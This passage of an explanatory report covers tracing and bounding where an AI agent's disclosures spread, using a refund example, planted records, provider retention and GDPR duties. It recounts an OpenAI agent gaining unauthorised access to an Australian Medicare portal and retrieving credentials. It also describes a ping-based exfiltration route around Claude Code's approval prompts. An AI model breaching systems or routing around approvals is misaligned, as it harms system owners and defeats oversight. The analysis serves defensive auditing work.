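The lower estimate counts the logged readers at destinations where the shop has confirmed that the data arrived. The upper estimate counts everyone with access at every destination that the shop can't rule out. If *V*ᵢ is the set of logged viewers at destination *i*, and *A*ᵢ is the set of people with access, then

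lower = |*V*₁ ∪ *V*₂ ∪ …|, over confirmed destinations,

upper = |*A*₁ ∪ *A*₂ ∪ …|, over possible destinations.

The symbol ∪ denotes the union of the sets, which includes each person only once, so the lower estimate is 6 + 55 − 4 = 57 and the upper estimate is 200 + 3 = 203. Adding the rows without removing duplicates would give 61 and 243.

The shop can rule out the carrier's website as a destination because the gateway log contains the full text of the query in A3, which is only a tracking number. Labels alone couldn't rule it out, so without that text the shop would have to add an unknown number of people at the carrier to its estimate.

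The figure of 203 also covers only the three places in the table. It leaves out the model provider, the administrators who can open the shop's logs and the agent's memory, and anyone the courier firm forwarded the email to. The shop could add guesses for these groups, but the total would look more reliable than it is. It would be more useful to report that 57 people opened a page containing the information, that 203 had access to it at the three places, and that it is not known who received copies from the courier firm.

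Some of the 203 people may already have been entitled to know. If 15 of the 40 staff are on the refund team and can already open the customer's record, the agent gave access to 188 new people. To correct the lower estimate in the same way, the shop has to compare names, because the totals don't show how many of the 57 are on the refund team.

The upper estimate can also grow after the agent has stopped. If new members can read the channel's old messages and ten people from outside these groups join next month, the estimate rises to 213. Deleting the post would prevent this increase, but it wouldn't undo the 55 views.

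### A logged view and a noticed fact

A view in the log means an account displayed a page. The ticket from A4 is ten words long, so anyone who opened it probably noticed the bankruptcy. But a member might open the channel to look for the holiday rota and scroll past sixty messages, and the chat service could log all sixty as seen. Some of the 55 viewers might not be people, if the log includes a search program or an assistant that reads the channel for an employee.

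The log can also miss people who know about the bankruptcy. A phone notification may show a member the whole message without them opening the channel, or a colleague may mention it at lunch. So the number of people who know could be below or above 57. The lower estimate counts recorded access, and the shop shouldn't present it as the minimum number of people who know.

Someone who opened the ticket before the agent added its summary didn't see the summary, so the shop should count only later views.

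### What one missing channel does to the upper figure

The upper estimate holds only if the shop has recorded every way the data can get out. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* uses the term "complete mediation" for a similar requirement in access control, that a monitor must check every request and nothing can bypass it.

Suppose the agent also ran a script that uploaded the case summary to a public file host, and the gateway didn't log it. The shop would still calculate 203, even though anyone with the link could read the summary. Missing one destination out of four can make the count too low by much more than a quarter, because that destination may have more readers than the other three combined.

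Such channels can be easy to overlook. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Claude Code required human approval for many commands that could contact unknown domains, but not for "ping", which tests a network connection. Ping first looks up the domain's address, and that lookup could carry data to whoever controlled the domain. A company that used the approval records as its list of destinations would have missed this destination.

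A missing channel does less damage to the lower estimate, since finding it can only add readers to the 57 already counted.

### Narrowing the gap

Audit logs from the receiving services help most. If the logs for the ticket and the channel are complete, the shop can exclude the 143 channel members who opened neither. That leaves the 57 logged readers and the three people at the courier firm, so at most 60 people have read the information at these places so far. But the logs are complete only if they include notifications, search previews, exports and reads by other software, which the shop needs to check with each service.

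The shop can also send links instead of text. If the agent's post in A7 had linked to the ticket without repeating the note, only the 40 people with access to the ticket could have used the link to read it. With the courier's three people, the upper estimate would have been 43. For the courier, the agent could link to a page on the shop's server that requires each reader to sign in and expires after a week. The shop would then have a log of who opened the page. Expiry doesn't affect screenshots or text that a reader has copied into another email.

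Where the shop can't see the log, its contract can require the courier firm to report, for example, who opened a message, whether anyone forwarded it and when the firm deleted it. A report of "no evidence of forwarding" is useful if the firm searched its mail log for the whole period, but almost useless if it keeps no mail log. The contract should therefore also require the firm to name the systems it searched and the dates they covered. A small shop may lack the bargaining power to get these terms. If so, it would do better to stop its agent from sending customers' financial details to couriers.

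### Planted records

A planted record is fake data that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so any use suggests that somebody has copied or misused it. *PHANTOM* (2026), which proposes a way to generate such data, gives a short history. Spitzner described four kinds: fake user accounts, artificial files, dummy database records and synthetic credentials. Juels and Rivest added decoy password hashes. Someone who steals and cracks a password database can't tell which entries are decoys, and logging in with one alerts the server. The Canarytokens service later made it easy to place markers in web addresses, documents and domain names.

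The shop could invent a customer with an email address and phone number used nowhere else. If a debt adviser writes to that address, the record has reached someone outside the shop. An invented customer who never asks for a refund may reveal that someone has copied the whole database, but the agent discloses information about the customers it is working on, so it would have no reason to mention this one to a courier. To test what the agent discloses, the shop would have to open a fake refund for the invented customer and let the agent arrange a real collection. Even then, the shop would learn only what happened to the invented customer's details, and could only infer that the courier firm might treat real customers' details the same way.

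There is little evidence on how well planted records work with agents, and most of it concerns leaks from the agent itself. NeuroTaint's planted markers did well on TaintBench, but NeuroTaint checks for them only in the agent's own trace, which doesn't cover what a recipient does later.

*Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) places fake credentials in the agent's context and keeps the real ones in a separate store that only the tool software reads. No task requires the fake credentials, so if one appears in the agent's output, the software can report a leak without judging whether the disclosure was appropriate. The system also monitors the model's internal activity before it produces any output, and keeps a running estimate of how much has leaked over several turns. It doesn't cover credentials that the agent passes in structured tool-call arguments, though the paper calls covering them an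 important extension. In the refund example, the ticket, the email and the memory note are all tool calls, so a defence with this limit would leave all three unexamined.

The bankruptcy note also differs from a credential. A leaked password is useful only if the agent copies it exactly, so a planted fake is easy to recognise. News of the bankruptcy can do harm even when the agent paraphrases it, and paraphrasing removes a planted marker.

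Silence from a planted record is weak evidence. Suppose the shop thinks there is a 20% chance that the courier firm passes on customers' details, and that the invented customer would reveal this 30% of the time if it happened. If nobody has contacted the invented customer after several months, the probability falls to

(0.20 × 0.70) / (0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80) ≈ 0.15.

The shop's estimate has gone from 20% to 15%, which hardly justifies telling customers that their details are safe. A call to the invented phone number from someone who asks for the customer by name would be much stronger evidence. An alert from a marked link is in between, since mail security software often opens links before anyone has seen them.

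### Copies held by model and tool providers

The model provider received 13 passages about the bankruptcy during the first session of the refund, and its contract determines how long it can keep them. OpenAI's standard API terms, published in 2025, let it keep prompts and responses in logs for up to 30 days to detect abuse, or longer if the law required it. Approved customers could have zero data retention, which kept this content out of those logs. If a 30-day limit applied to the refund of 15 September 2026, the passages from the first session would be deleted by 15 October, and those from the second session a week later.

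A published retention limit can have exceptions that neither the provider nor the customer expects. In May 2025, a US court hearing a copyright case brought by the *New York Times* ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The ongoing obligation ended that September. During those months, an investigator who had read only the standard terms would have assumed that 31-day-old outputs no longer existed.

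Retention terms also change, so the shop should save the version in force on the day of each session. The shop needs to know whether the provider stores conversations separately from its abuse logs, which employees or contractors can read them, and whether features such as file storage have their own limits. A provider won't normally tell a customer how many of its staff could have opened a particular log, so the shop can record the provider as a holder of the data, with an end date, but can't add the provider's staff to the count of 203.

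Every other service involved in the refund has its own terms. The company that hosts the ticket system may keep deleted tickets in backups, and the chat service may keep deleted messages for legal purposes. Zero retention at the model provider doesn't affect these copies, or any copy held by an outside tool that the agent used once to translate a document.

### The Medicare portal case

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government website, and the published record shows that people could still say little about the copied files months later. OpenAI had asked an experimental internal model to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces much of the company's statement about the incident. According to that statement, the model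 had trouble finding the figures and discovered a way to gain non-public access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal run by the agency Services Australia. It then searched technical information and source code there for the answer.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent enters the portal (early on 19 June in Canberra) |
| 11–12 August | OpenAI identifies the incident in a review of earlier runs |
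| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public Services Australia address for security tip-offs |
| 11 September | Agency staff notice the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese discloses the breach |

The first date is from The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). The Canberra times are from documents tabled in parliament and summarised in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) dates OpenAI's discovery to 11 August, while the documents show that its security team had recorded the incident by the 12th.

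The agency received the email 84 days after the breach. A service that deletes its access logs after 30 or 60 days would have had no logs of the breach left by then. No one on the government side had noticed the breach in the meantime, and Albanese said the investigation would look into why, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. For almost three months, then, OpenAI was the only party known to have a usable record of the breach its agent had caused.

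OpenAI's account of what the agent took also changed. The email of 10 September reported "no evidence" that the model had accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials. On 28 September the company published *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), which listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved, according to Gibson and Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). In the statement, OpenAI still denied any access to individual patient records. The first message may have been an honest summary of an unfinished review, but anyone who read "no evidence" as "no access" would have been wrong about the credentials for 18 days.

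The public statements answer the first two of the four questions fairly well. The model retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and it wrote files to the server. The September email mentions only a small test file, which the model created and read back. Officials said the portal held aggregate statistics and was separate from the systems for individual claims, which makes it more plausible that no patient records were involved.

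There is much less information about where the retrieved material went afterwards. It must have reached OpenAI's systems, because the model examined it there. OpenAI could still reconstruct the run almost eight weeks later and offered the agency "supporting evidence", so it had kept some record, which may contain text from the files. In the published passages of its email and statement, OpenAI doesn't say who could open that record, whether it had deleted the files, or whether it had used the run to train a model. Albanese said that current evidence showed no broader compromise of the network, but his statement concerns the government's systems, not the copies that left them.

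Later official work hasn't publicly filled this gap. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review but released neither the findings nor the report, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Information Age reports that OpenAI was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data on possible incidents and had informed more than 100 organisations. OpenAI's review goes back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times, so records of some internal runs evidently survive for many months. Those records are useful to investigators, but if the runs copied sensitive files, the copies may have survived too.

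An outsider therefore can't calculate an upper estimate for the Medicare files. The lack of an estimate may not matter much for the credentials, because Services Australia can change them and make every copy useless. It can't make copies of the source code and internal files useless this way.

### What the GDPR requires

Two duties in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the UK's version of it depend on these records. Both duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. In the refund example, the controller is the shop.

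When the shop corrects, erases or restricts the use of personal data under the regulation, Article 19 requires it to tell each recipient it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If the customer asks, the shop also has to tell them who those recipients are.

Recipients in this sense are mostly organisations. In the 2023 *Pankki S* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a bank's employees were not recipients when they consulted a customer's data on the bank's instructions. The refund's list of recipients would therefore include the courier firm and the model provider, but probably none of the 200 staff in the channel if they were acting on the shop's instructions.

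If the shop uses the upper estimate and notifies every organisation that might have the data, it may disclose the data to some that never received it. Suppose the shop told the carrier that it had erased a note about the customer's bankruptcy. The carrier had received only a tracking number, so it would learn of the bankruptcy from the notice. To comply with Article 19 without disclosing the data further, the shop has to know which messages carried it.

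Article 33 covers personal data breaches, which include unauthorised disclosure through a breach of security. The shop has to notify the data protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless it is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and limiting it to high-risk breaches, so a company should check which version is in force. The shop's lawyers might argue over whether A5 qualifies, since the agent had permission to send email, but regulators generally treat an email to the wrong person as a breach.

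| Duty | Record that could meet it |
|---|---|
| Tell each recipient about a correction or erasure | The destination and text of each message, linked to the customer's record |
| Name the recipients if the customer asks | The same list |
| Notify in time | The date and time when staff confirmed the disclosure |
| Give the approximate numbers of people and records affected, where possible | The source records linked to the message |
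| Describe the likely consequences | The text sent, the access lists and the view logs |
| Document every breach, including those the shop need not report | A preserved copy of all of these |

Article 33 requires the shop to report how many people's data the breach affected, which in the refund example is one. The figures of 57 and 203 belong under likely consequences, where they help the authority judge how far the information could travel. If the shop doesn't have them within three days, it can report what it has and send the rest in stages. Kwon told the Australian hearing that OpenAI had learned that it is better to inform those affected "even with partial information".

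Even if the Medicare portal had been in the EU, Article 33 might not have required anyone to report the breach. It covers only personal data, and OpenAI's review found no access to individual records. Any duty would also have fallen on the agency as data controller, and the agency didn't know about the breach. The Australian government has accepted a recommendation that fits this case more closely. According to Bot Mutiny, it calls on the government to consider mandatory AI safety reporting with fixed deadlines, including for cyber incidents caused by agents.
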